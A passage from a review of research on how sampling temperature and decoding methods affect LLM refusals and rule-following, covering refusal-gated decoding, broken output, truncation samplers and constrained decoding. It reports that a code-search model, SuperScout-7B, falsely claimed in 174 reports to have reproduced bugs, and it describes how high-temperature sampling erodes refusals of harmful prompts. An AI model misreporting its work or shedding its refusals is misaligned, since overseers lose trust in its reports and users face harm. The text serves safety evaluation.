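| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Broken or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

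A program that recognises refusals by their opening phrases would report a drop in the refusal rate from 72.5% to 47.3% between T = 1.0 and T = 2.0. According to the judge models, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. The string search would therefore exaggerate the effect of temperature about eightfold, because it would miss more refusals as their wording changed.

### Refusal-gated decoding

The uniform openings led Howard and colleagues to a remedy they call refusal-gated decoding. Before allowing any sampling, it checks how the model's greedy answer would begin.

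1. The decoder generates the answer greedily, one token at a time, and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. "I" could still become "I'm sorry", so the decoder continues. "Here is" couldn't become any opening on the list.
2. As soon as the text rules out every opening on the list, the decoder discards it and samples a new answer to the original prompt at the requested temperature.
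3. If the text turns into a known refusal, the decoder finishes it greedily and returns it to the user.

The list combines a standard set of phrases, a few that the researchers wrote by hand, and 2 to 20 that they learned for each model. Each learned phrase had to indicate a refusal at least 98% of the time.

The decoder throws away the greedy text in the second step, so that text doesn't influence the sampled answer. Prompts that pass the check get exactly the same distribution of answers as under ordinary sampling, which preserves the variety that a high temperature provides. Some other methods instead adjust the model's probabilities on every prompt.

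At T = 2.0, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that lost their refusal in at least one of ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. Generating a complete greedy answer first worked equally well but nearly doubled response time. On prompts the model didn't refuse, the gate typically needed only one to three extra tokens and increased median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%.

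A faster version uses the classifier on the model's internal state to skip the greedy check when the outcome is clear. It added at most 0.5% to the median response time. For six of the seven models, that figure excludes the time spent calculating the internal states, which the researchers did in advance. The Llama test included that time, and the increase was about 0.2%.

Separate classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content preserved a similar share of refusals. But they also triggered greedy decoding for many prompts that the model would have answered, up to 77% of those in JailbreakBench for one classifier, so those prompts lost the benefit of sampling at a high temperature.

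The list of openings is the gate's main weak point. It missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of the missed refusals across the seven models began by deflecting, by criticising the request or by declining in words that weren't on the list. Only about 8% began as if the model were going to comply. When sampled, the models still refuse most of the prompts where the list missed a refusal.

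The gate also preserves the mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding. It adds no protection when greedy decoding answers a harmful request, and when greedy decoding refuses a harmless one, the user gets that refusal every time, whereas ordinary sampling sometimes gives an answer. The share of harmless prompts answered was therefore 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate than with ordinary sampling. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the gate out, since it is part of the decoding software.

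### Why the results differ

Two models appear in both Larsen's study and Howard and colleagues', which allows a closer comparison.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen: mixed labels in five samples, T = 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Howard and colleagues: lost refusal in ten samples, T = 1.0 | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| Howard and colleagues: lost refusal in ten samples, T = 2.0 | 15.6% | 25.1% |

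Llama was slightly less stable than Qwen in Larsen's experiment, but far more stable than Qwen in Howard and colleagues' experiment at the same temperature. Llama's rate of mixed results fell from 23.6% in the first experiment to 3.2% in the second. The number of samples can't explain this drop, because Howard and colleagues took more samples, which should have produced more mixed results.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured changes differently. Larsen counted any change among three labels, so one partial answer among four refusals was a flip. Howard and colleagues used two labels and counted only changes from a refusal under greedy decoding to a coherent non-refusal. They also judged identical answers only once, which removed the kind of judge noise that Larsen found. The prompts differed too, and Larsen's included over 100 copyright requests, most of which were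 unstable.

Truncation probably explains some of the rest. Larsen sampled from the whole vocabulary. Howard and colleagues used top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20 for Qwen, and p-less sampling for Llama, which adapts its cut-off to how widely the probabilities are spread. If the refusal token is nearly certain, such a sampler may remove every alternative, so the model refuses every time. Neither study varied truncation while keeping the prompts and labels fixed, so it is unclear how much of Llama's apparent stability comes from the sampler rather than the model. Running Larsen's prompts at T = 1.0 with and without p-less sampling would answer this.

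Truncation also determines whether refusals can be measured at all at high temperatures. In a pilot, Howard and colleagues tried Llama with its default top-p of 0.9, and their program flagged 70.5% of the answers as broken at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. Gibberish counts as neither a surviving refusal nor a lost one, so with those settings almost no greedy refusals would have survived at T = 2.0, and almost none would have counted as lost. The same results would have supported both the claim that Llama stops refusing at high temperature and the claim that it almost never complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

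Broken output affects the published figures less. Qwen3.8-27B kept only 84% of its greedy refusals on WildJailbreak at T = 2.0, the lowest figure in the study. Up to 7% of its samples there were broken, so a substantial part of the missing 16% may have been unreadable text rather than answers to harmful requests. The any-of-10 rates avoid this problem because they count only coherent non-refusals. On that measure Gemma-4-E4B was less reliable, at 38.2% compared with 28.4% for Qwen3.8-27B.

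## Broken output at high temperature, and other decoding rules

In a pilot for the refusal experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote almost only gibberish at T = 2.0 with its default top-p setting. La Rosa used questions with one correct answer to measure the temperature at which this breakdown starts and which models it affects. The only rule in the prompts was to end with a fixed sentence, but the results matter for any test of rule-following, because a grader may count broken output as a violation, as obedience or as neither.

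### Fragile and robust models

La Rosa tested thirteen instruction-tuned open-weight models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro. Every model answered with greedy decoding and with untruncated sampling at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with six truncation settings. Four of these apply top-p, top-k, min-p or top-nσ after the temperature, and two apply top-p or min-p before it. Models answered each question three times at every sampled setting.

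The table shows MMLU-Pro accuracy under plain sampling. The last column shows how much the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit increased from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3.

| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Points lost | Increase in answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 38 | 75 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 37 | 82 points |
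| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29 | 13 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 19 | 38 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 17 | 21 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 17 | 29 points |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 9 | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 7 | 7 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 5 | 6 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 3 | 11 points |
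| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 3 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 1 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | −1 | 2 points |

La Rosa calls the first six models fragile and the other seven robust. Five of the six fragile models lost most of their accuracy between T = 1.0 and T = 1.3, above the usual default settings. Hermes-3 had already lost more than half of its total by T = 1.0.

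Neither size nor age predicts which models are fragile. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, barely changed. Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, lost 29 points, while the older Qwen models lost little. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than twice as much as its predecessor, Llama-3-8B.

Longer answers do seem to be more sensitive to temperature, as predicted. On GSM8K, where the median answer at T = 0.7 was about half as long as on MMLU-Pro, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 12 points (30 and 38, respectively). However, the two tasks also differ in other ways.

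The boundary between the groups is less certain than the extremes. With only 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 9 to 25 points for Llama-3-8B and from 1 to 18 for Mistral-7B. Mistral also started with low accuracy, so it had little to lose. "Robust" here only means robust up to T = 1.3. In a further sweep with plain sampling, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro by T = 1.5, and neither answered any question correctly at T = 2.0.

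### What replaced the correct answers

Accuracy can fall because a model gives more wrong answers or because it gives fewer answers. To separate the two, La Rosa sorted the MMLU-Pro outputs into correct answers, wrong answers, and unusable outputs, which hit the token limit or contained no answer the grading program could read. In the six fragile models, the share of unusable outputs rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while the share of wrong answers fell or stayed flat. In the robust models, the share of unusable outputs changed by at most 11 points.

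The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B, where broken output replaced both right and wrong answers as temperature rose. At T = 0.7, about 119 of its 150 outputs ended with the requested sentence, 72 with the right answer and 47 with a wrong one. At T = 1.3, only 19 ended that way, 15 with the right answer and 4 with a wrong one.

The share of Llama's completed answers that were right rose from 61% to 79% at T = 1.3, but this doesn't show that the model became more accurate, because the completed answers came from easier questions. Greedy decoding scored 56% on the questions with completed answers at T = 0.7 and 79% on those with completed answers at T = 1.3.

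Excluding broken output from a test of rule-following carries the same risk. If the prompts that most often produce gibberish are also the ones where the model tends to break the rule, the violation rate among readable answers will fall even though the model follows the rule no better.

Besides breaking some outputs, sampling probably made some of the completed answers worse. On the questions where Hermes-3 still completed an answer at T = 1.3, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 64% under greedy decoding. The gaps for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B were smaller, at 4 and 11 points. The overall share of wrong answers still didn't rise, because so many outputs never reached an answer.

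La Rosa prints two of Llama's broken outputs. Both start with sensible steps, then turn into unrelated words partway through and continue that way until the limit. A grader that reads only the opening would find nothing wrong.

La Rosa checked what the categories contained by having a judge model label 152 outputs from four models, with the source model and temperature hidden. Among the three robust models' outputs that hit the token limit at T = 1.3, the judge labelled only 8 of 21 as degenerate. Of 26 outputs that the grading program couldn't read, 15 contained a clear answer in an unexpected form. Counts of token-limit hits and unreadable answers therefore overstate how often robust models break down.

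Llama-3.1-8B was the only fragile model in this sample, so the evidence that the other five models' lost answers turned into gibberish is indirect. This evidence is weakest for OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5, which often hit the limit even at T = 0.7.

Still, the share of outputs that hit the limit and the share that end with the requested sentence are useful warning signs. Changes in these rates were enough to identify the fragile models in every run of the study, even without information about which answers were correct. A researcher could check for such changes on the prompts of a rule-following test before interpreting its violation rates.

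### Engine, precision and post-training

Most of the models ran in llama.cpp with their parameters stored in 8 bits, so a fault in the engine or the conversion could have caused the breakdown. La Rosa therefore reran Llama-3.2-3B in a second engine, Hugging Face Transformers, with its official 16-bit parameters. The model lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 38 and 37 in the first engine. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed in the second engine, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy again held steady. The check shows that the collapse recurs, but the confidence intervals for the differences between engines, about 20 points wide, were too wide to establish that it is equally large.

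Lower precision didn't change which models were affected. At all four precision levels tested, Llama-3.1-8B lost at least 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and no robust model in that comparison lost more than 12 on either task.

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, did make a difference. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their post-training, but Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy. This partly supports Grover's conclusion that tuning determines robustness to temperature. However, all thirteen models are tuned and six still broke down, so tuning doesn't guarantee robustness. La Rosa didn't test any base models and can't say which part of post-training matters.

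The first 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business. La Rosa retested three models on a second set from all 14 subjects and got similar results, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 44.7% to 1.3%. A model labeled robust may not be robust when it reasons at length before answering. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 3, though this check used only 25 questions.

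### One set of outputs, three failure rates

Suppose an insurance company tells its assistant to reply in JSON, never name a certain rival, and decline requests for medical advice. A tester sends 100 requests for medical advice at T = 0.7 and the same 100 at T = 1.3. At T = 0.7, all the replies are readable, and the assistant breaks each rule in 10 of them. At T = 1.3, 40 replies are gibberish, and the assistant breaks each rule in 6 of the 60 readable ones, which is still 10%.

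| Rule | How the grader treats gibberish | Failure rate, T = 0.7 | Failure rate, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | As a violation | 10% | 46% |
| Don't name the rival | As obedience | 10% | 6% |
| Decline medical advice | Leaves it out | 10% | 10% |

The same 100 outputs at T = 1.3 can suggest that a higher temperature makes the assistant much worse at following rules, slightly better, or no different, even though its behaviour in readable replies hasn't changed.

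The 6% figure is based on the assumption that no gibberish contains the rival's name. That is reasonable for random words. If a model picked 700 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, a given token would appear in only about 0.5% of replies. But a reply that starts sensibly can name the rival before it turns into gibberish, and a string search would then find a real violation inside a broken output.

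Safety tests vary most in how they treat gibberish. *SafeCoT* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that process images, includes a grader that looks for listed refusal phrases and classifies every other answer as "accept". With that grader, the failure rate for the third rule at T = 1.3 would be 46% if none of the gibberish contained a refusal phrase, and 6% if every broken reply opened with one.

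Larsen gave the judge model no label for broken text, so the judge had to classify any such text as a refusal, partial help or compliance. La Rosa's results suggest that this could have affected the figures for Llama 3.1. The share of Llama 3.1's outputs that hit the limit rose from 11% at T = 0.7 to 22% at T = 1.0 on MMLU-Pro, but didn't rise on GSM8K, where the answers were shorter. Larsen's suggestion that incoherence helps explain Llama 3.1's low compliance at T = 1.0 is therefore more plausible if the answers to harmful requests were long.

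*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids the problem by giving its judge one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that also contains harmful content. Readers can use the counts for each label to calculate the failure rate in whichever way suits their question.

### When truncation helps

Truncation should reduce broken output by removing the long tail of unlikely tokens. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the four levels of precision. With greedy decoding, the model scored 54.0%.

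| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Top-k 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p 0.05, after temperature | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Min-p 0.05, before temperature | 51.2% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ 1.0 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

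At T = 1.3, applying top-p before the temperature step instead of after it more than doubled accuracy, for the same reason as in the beach example. At T = 0.7, the order made almost no difference.

Every sampler improved accuracy at T = 1.3 on all four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation. The best sampler for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. La Rosa picked the best sampler after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would probably recover less accuracy.

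On the robust models, truncation made no measurable difference at T = 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain across 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, with an upper confidence bound of 9 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. At T = 1.3, gains reached up to 9 points. The statistically clear ones were in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the three robust models that had lost the most.

This pattern matters when judging claims for new samplers, because their developers usually report the largest gains at temperatures where plain sampling fails. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports near-total collapse with top-p at T = 2 on reasoning tasks, but only a modest decline with its own sampler. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), a variant of the new sampler scored best on a set of common-sense questions at T = 2.0, the temperature at which every other method scored worst. Both papers test their authors' own method.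 La Rosa also cites a reanalysis of min-p by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who tried the same number of settings for each sampler and found no distinguishable advantage for min-p.

*Min-k Sampling* reports how often a judge model preferred its sampler's answers with Llama-3 on instructions without a single right answer. The win rate was 58.6% at T = 1 and 52.8% at T = 10. These figures don't show whether the answers obeyed a particular rule, so the violation rate could still differ considerably between the two temperatures.

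Restoring readable text isn't the same as restoring obedience, since truncation always keeps the model's favourite token, even when a rule forbids it.

### Adding variety without raising the temperature

Some samplers can make text more varied at the same temperature. One of them, XTC ("exclude top choices"), acts only when at least two tokens have a probability above a threshold, for example 10%. It then sometimes removes all of those tokens except the least likely.

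*XTC* tests how its decoding rule affects instruction-following in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. It reports the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed the instructions and the increase in Distinct-2, the share of word pairs in a text that are unique.

| Setting | IFEval | Change | Increase in Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 81.2% | – | – |
| XTC Light (acts on 25% of eligible steps) | 80.8% | −0.4 points | 8.0% |
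| XTC Medium (acts on 50% of eligible steps) | 79.5% | −1.7 points | 13.5% |
| T = 1.15 | 72.4% | −8.8 points | 14.0% |

The higher temperature increased variety by almost the same amount as XTC but reduced instruction-following about five times as much. The developers attribute this to which steps each method changes. If an instruction makes one token more than 90% likely, no other token can reach the 10% threshold, so XTC doesn't change that step. Temperature changes every step. By the odds formula, raising T from 1 to 1.15 increases a 0.1% chance of a slip to about 0.25%, and a long answer has hundreds of steps where a slip can occur.

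This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. If the test used each of IFEval's roughly 540 prompts once, the standard error of each score would be just under two points. The drop at T = 1.15 would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the 1.7-point drop could easily be noise.

The comparison also lacks a run at T = 1.15 with top-p or min-p. Either method might have preserved much of the score if broken output caused part of the loss, but the paper doesn't count broken output separately. Gibberish raises Distinct-2 because random words rarely form the same pair twice, so equal Distinct-2 scores don't guarantee equally useful variety.

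For some rules, XTC could do more harm than temperature. Suppose an allowed word has a probability of 0.7 and a forbidden word 0.3. XTC Medium removes the allowed word half the time, which raises the violation rate from 30% to 65%, while raising the temperature to 1.15 raises it only to 32%. If the probabilities are swapped, XTC Medium lowers the violation rate from 70% to 35%, while a temperature of 1.15 lowers it only to 68%.

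XTC's developers warn against using it where exactness matters. The pass rate on code fell significantly once XTC acted on more than 15% of eligible steps, and the safe limit for extracting structured data was 20%. XTC Medium, the setting that did well on IFEval, exceeds both limits.

### Enforcing the rule during decoding

Software can also block violations at every step, as in the Taboo experiments. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested this at several temperatures with TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that mixes up types of data, such as text and numbers. The decoder accepts a token only if the program so far, with that token added, could still become a valid one. Otherwise, it tries another token.

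Six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote programs for 159 problems, ten times at each of three temperatures, with and without enforcement. The table shows the weakest model, the strongest and CodeLlama-34B. "Compiles" means the compiler accepts the program, and "works" means the program also passes the problem's tests.

| Model | Measure | Enforcement | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
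|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Compiles | On | 90.7% | 93.2% | 87.6% |
| | | Off | 91.8% | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| | Works | On | 32.0% | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| | | Off | 35.7% | 33.6% | 28.5% |
| CodeLlama-34B | Compiles | On | 94.9% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| | | Off | 92.6% | 93.3% | 85.5% |
| | Works | On | 46.5% | 45.0% | 39.4% |
| | | Off | 50.3% | 49.9% | 40.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Compiles | On | 90.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
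| | | Off | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| | Works | On | 72.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| | | Off | 82.3% | 81.9% | 81.5% |

Enforcement kept the compile rate fairly stable as temperature rose. Between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0, CodeLlama's rate fell by about 3 points with enforcement and 7 without. In the figures Biagiola and colleagues report, enforcement clearly helped mainly the weaker models, though they write that it generally improves the compile rate. Qwen's programs compiled more often without enforcement at every temperature.

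None of the models wrote more working programs with enforcement at any temperature. Enforcement made the results significantly worse in every case except for Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama at T = 1.0, where the difference was not significant.

Most of the invalid programs under enforcement were unfinished. Biagiola and colleagues stopped each attempt after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, and Gemma-2-2B ran out of time or tokens on 9.5% of attempts at T = 1.0. Without enforcement, this almost never happened. Apart from these cases, only 0.69% of programs under enforcement were invalid. Enforcement replaced some violations with another kind of failure, so a test that left out unfinished programs would make enforcement look almost perfect.

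The checking software caused much of the trouble by rejecting some valid programs. Without enforcement, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the software would have rejected 982 of them. For instance, it didn't allow a program to call a function before defining it. In one problem, the model started to call "isPalindrome", which it hadn't defined yet. The software blocked the name after "is", and the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution sent the model into a loop that lasted until it ran out of time or tokens.

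The side effects of enforcement seem to be smaller at a higher temperature. Programs written under enforcement were significantly less probable, according to the model's own scores, on an average of 22% of problems at T = 0.1 and 16% at T = 1.0. The gap in working programs also narrowed at the higher temperature for five of the six models, but never closed.

Enforcing a grammar can help when the software accepts everything that is valid. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Enforcing its full grammar raised the share of files that exactly matched the reference from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. It made no difference for Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, which rarely made syntax errors without it. But when they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, the 80B model's exact matches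 fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. All the TOML tests used T = 0.1, so it is unknown whether enforcing a complete grammar would help more at higher temperatures, where models make more syntax errors.

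## Short temperature checks inside studies of other questions

Some evidence about temperature comes from papers on other subjects. Researchers run a study at one temperature, then rerun part of it at another to see whether the main result holds. These checks usually cover one model and one extra temperature, and may fill only a paragraph of an appendix. They can still be useful because the studies include long conversations and tool use, which the sweeps left out, and some tested recent commercial models.

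### Constraints in a long conversation

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models keep to a research brief while a user asks for one improvement after another. Each of the 38 briefs had five to eight hard constraints. In the pressure condition, the model wrote a proposal, received four requests to make it more novel or rigorous, and then wrote a final version. In the neutral condition, the user only said "Continue." The checkpoint condition was the same as the pressure condition, except that the model twice had to pause and go over the brief again.

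One brief, for a study of measles outbreaks, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and repeated that figure in every later version. When asked after the fifth turn to restate the constraints, it gave the correct number. An early mistake can persist because the model's input includes its own earlier text.

Five of the seven models ran at T = 0.7, but the two Gemini models ran at 1.0, as their provider recommends. To check whether the higher temperature explained Flash-Lite's 76.3% violation rate under pressure, Kruthof reran it at 0.7, with two runs per brief in each condition. The table shows the share of runs whose final proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint, as rated by a judge model. The 95% margins treat all runs as independent.

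| Condition | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Change at the lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 82.9% (63 of 76) | 76.3% (58 of 76) | +6.6 points (± 13) |
| Pressure with checkpoints | 59.2% (45 of 76) | 72.4% (55 of 76) | −13.2 points (± 15) |
| Neutral | 23.7% (18 of 76) | 27.6% (21 of 76) | −3.9 points (± 14) |

For the pressure condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.829 × 0.171 / 76 + 0.763 × 0.237 / 76) ≈ 0.065

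or 6.5 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 13. The interval therefore runs from a violation rate 6 points lower at T = 0.7 to one 19 points higher. That makes a large benefit from the lower temperature unlikely. It doesn't show that temperature has no effect, since a small benefit and a considerable harm are both compatible with the data.

The runs aren't fully independent, because each brief appears twice at each temperature. If both runs on a brief always had the same outcome, each temperature would have only 38 independent results and the margin would grow to about 18 points. The lower temperature might then reduce violations by as much as 11 points. But both temperatures used the same briefs, so comparing results brief by brief would remove some of the noise. Kruthof's published scores make that comparison possible.

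Kruthof's conclusion that temperature doesn't explain the violations under pressure is well supported. Pressure raised the violation rate above the neutral condition by 49 percentage points at T = 1.0 and by 59 at T = 0.7. The five models run at T = 0.7 and scored by the same judge had violation rates under pressure ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, so something other than temperature must explain the differences between them.

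The checkpoint condition is less reassuring, because the violation rate was 13 points lower at T = 0.7. That change is twice as large as the one under pressure and in the opposite direction, though zero is just within the margin of error. If the effect is real, going over the brief again helps much more at a lower temperature. Kruthof mentions the lower rates in both of the other conditions but cites only the pressure result when summarizing alternative explanations.

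The choice of judge also mattered more than the change of temperature. On the same pressure runs at T = 1.0, Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 76.3% and GPT-5.4 in 96.1%. Only Opus scored the rerun. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate would have had little room to rise. Across all the models, 91% of the pressure runs that Opus marked down had mild violations, in which a constraint was stretched or handled ambiguously.

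### Tool use

An assistant that can call tools, such as a program that looks up share prices, has to follow rules about when to call them and what to do with the results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested two such rules on 1,000 tasks. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from the one the model was likely to remember. A result counted as clean if the model called the tool and used its value. The other 250 were control tasks that the model was supposed to answer without a tool.

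The main study used T = 0 throughout. Soni then reran one model, QwQ-32B, at an unspecified higher temperature. By the rule-based grader, the rate of clean tool use rose from 75.47% to 75.60%, a net gain of one task out of 750. Outputs stuck in repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000.

Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points on the change in clean tool use, so this check is more precise than Kruthof's. But the net gain doesn't show how many tasks changed in each direction. The drop in repetition is plausible, because greedy decoding keeps repeating once repetition is the most likely continuation, while random sampling can break the loop. However, there were so few cases that chance could also explain the drop.

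Soni infers that the main conclusions don't depend on greedy decoding. That is reasonable for QwQ-32B, but the benchmark's most striking result concerned other models. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the control tasks and Llama-3.1-70B on 78%, while most other models almost never did. Sampling could have changed those rates far more than QwQ-32B's 1.6%. Rerunning the Llama models with sampling would have tested whether they prefer calling a tool strongly or only slightly, since greedy decoding gives the same result in both cases.

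*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026), a study of how quantization affects tool use in Polish-language assistants, found a much larger effect of sampling. Tasks included temperature conversions and weather alerts, and the model had to write each tool call as a JSON object with a fixed structure. If the program couldn't read even one call, the model failed the whole task.

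Prejzner ran the main study with greedy decoding, then reran the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model at T = 0.7, with three random seeds at each of two precisions. The table shows how many of the 67 tasks the model passed.

| Precision | Greedy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 54 | 8 | 49 | 48 |
| 3-bit | 48 | 13 | 43 | 51 |

Seeds 2 and 3 came fairly close to the greedy score, while seed 1 collapsed at both precisions. In the collapsed runs, the model began normally, then wrote malformed tool calls, and the errors carried over into later steps. If Prejzner had passed every answer whose only fault was its format, seed 1 would have passed 22 tasks at 8-bit precision and 30 at 3-bit. Passing every answer with a format error would have raised the totals to 52 and 59, but many of those answers also had other faults. Format errors therefore account for some of the collapse,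 and possibly most of it.

If the 67 tasks were independent, chance could not plausibly produce scores of 48 and 8 from the same model at the same temperature. So many tasks may have failed together because the software restarted the random number stream at every step, so the model sampled with the same sequence of random numbers each time it began a tool call. An unlucky number at the point where the JSON structure begins could then damage call after call. Prejzner points out that the restarts applied to all three seeds and don't by themselves explain why one collapsed. But the restarts do suggest that each run is closer to a single draw than to 67 separate ones, and that a different seeding method might have produced a moderate decline instead of two good runs and one collapse.

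Prejzner calls the result an observation rather than a finding, and takes it as a reason to measure at T = 0. The resulting score is steadier, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave at T = 0.7. There is also some variation at T = 0 that the score doesn't show. The test set contained pairs of tasks with identical prompts, and across the six precisions tested, the 11-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs on only 45 of 60 pairs.

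### When greedy decoding does worse

Some rules require a model to finish a task, and greedy decoding can make it less likely to do so. In *Scrouting* (2026), NS, Krishnan and colleagues trained a small model, SuperScout-7B, to search a software project for the files involved in a bug. The model explores the project over many turns and must end by writing a short report for a larger model, which attempts the repair. They tested SuperScout-7B once with greedy decoding and once at T = 0.9 on 450 bugs held out from training.

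| Measure | Greedy | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs for which the model wrote a report | 21.3% (96) | 71.8% (323) |
| Share of the relevant files named, per report | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Share of the relevant files named, over all bugs | 11.0% | 30.6% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Reports written at T = 0.9 were somewhat less complete on average, but there were more than three times as many of them. The greedy run lost 24 attempts to timeouts, which is too few to matter because the greedy rate would have been only 27% even if all 24 had ended in a report.

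A small chance at each turn can produce a gap of this kind over a long task. Suppose that at every turn the model has a 97% chance of continuing to search and a 3% chance of writing its report. Greedy decoding would then never stop searching, while sampling would have a 1 − 0.97^40, or 70%, chance of producing a report within 40 turns. These probabilities are only illustrative, and the real ones must vary, since greedy decoding did produce some reports. The same accumulation makes sampling riskier when a rule forbids an unlikely word, but here it helps because the rule requires the unlikely action.

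Greedy decoding may have produced reports mainly for the easier bugs. The averages would then cover different sets of bugs, so the lower quality per report under sampling doesn't necessarily mean that sampling made the model worse at finding files. On a separate set of 100 tasks, sampling tripled the number of reports and left their quality almost unchanged.

Writing more reports also gives the model more chances to make false statements. In a later test at T = 0.9, SuperScout-7B claimed in 249 of 266 reports that it had reproduced the bug, and NS and colleagues found that 174 of these claims were demonstrably false. They didn't repeat the test with greedy decoding, so it's unclear whether temperature contributed. If a rule requires a model both to write a report and to claim only what it has verified, a higher temperature could improve compliance with the first part but not the second.

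### Two kinds of error

A check that measures only one kind of error can make a shift in caution look like better rule-following. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models to accept a scientific claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. They wrote false claims in which the most noticeable part was true and a less noticeable part was wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about charts, but only 61% of these harder ones.

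Liu and colleagues then changed Gemini's instructions to make it stricter or more lenient. Stricter instructions led it to reject more of the hard false claims, but also more of the true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already strict, rejecting 95% of the ordinary false claims about charts and accepting only 53% of the true ones. If a temperature change made a model reject more claims of every kind, it would look like an improvement on a test with only false claims. ToolFailBench includes control tasks to avoid the same mistake, because without them a model that always calls a tool would seem to follow the rules well. But Soni's temperature check gives no result for the control tasks.

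In the main comparison, the commercial models ran at T = 1 and the open-weight Qwen3 models ran at 0.6 with extended reasoning on. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models, the temperature or the reasoning. Gemini's drop from 87% to 61% doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from the same model at the same setting. Rerunning the comparison at another temperature with about 200 claims of each kind would show only whether large drops persist. For scores near 85%, the margin of error on a difference between two such sets is about 7 points, so a rerun could show whether Gemini's drop disappears, but not whether GPT-5.4's 2-point drop on claims about tables does.

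### Choosing a check that could fail

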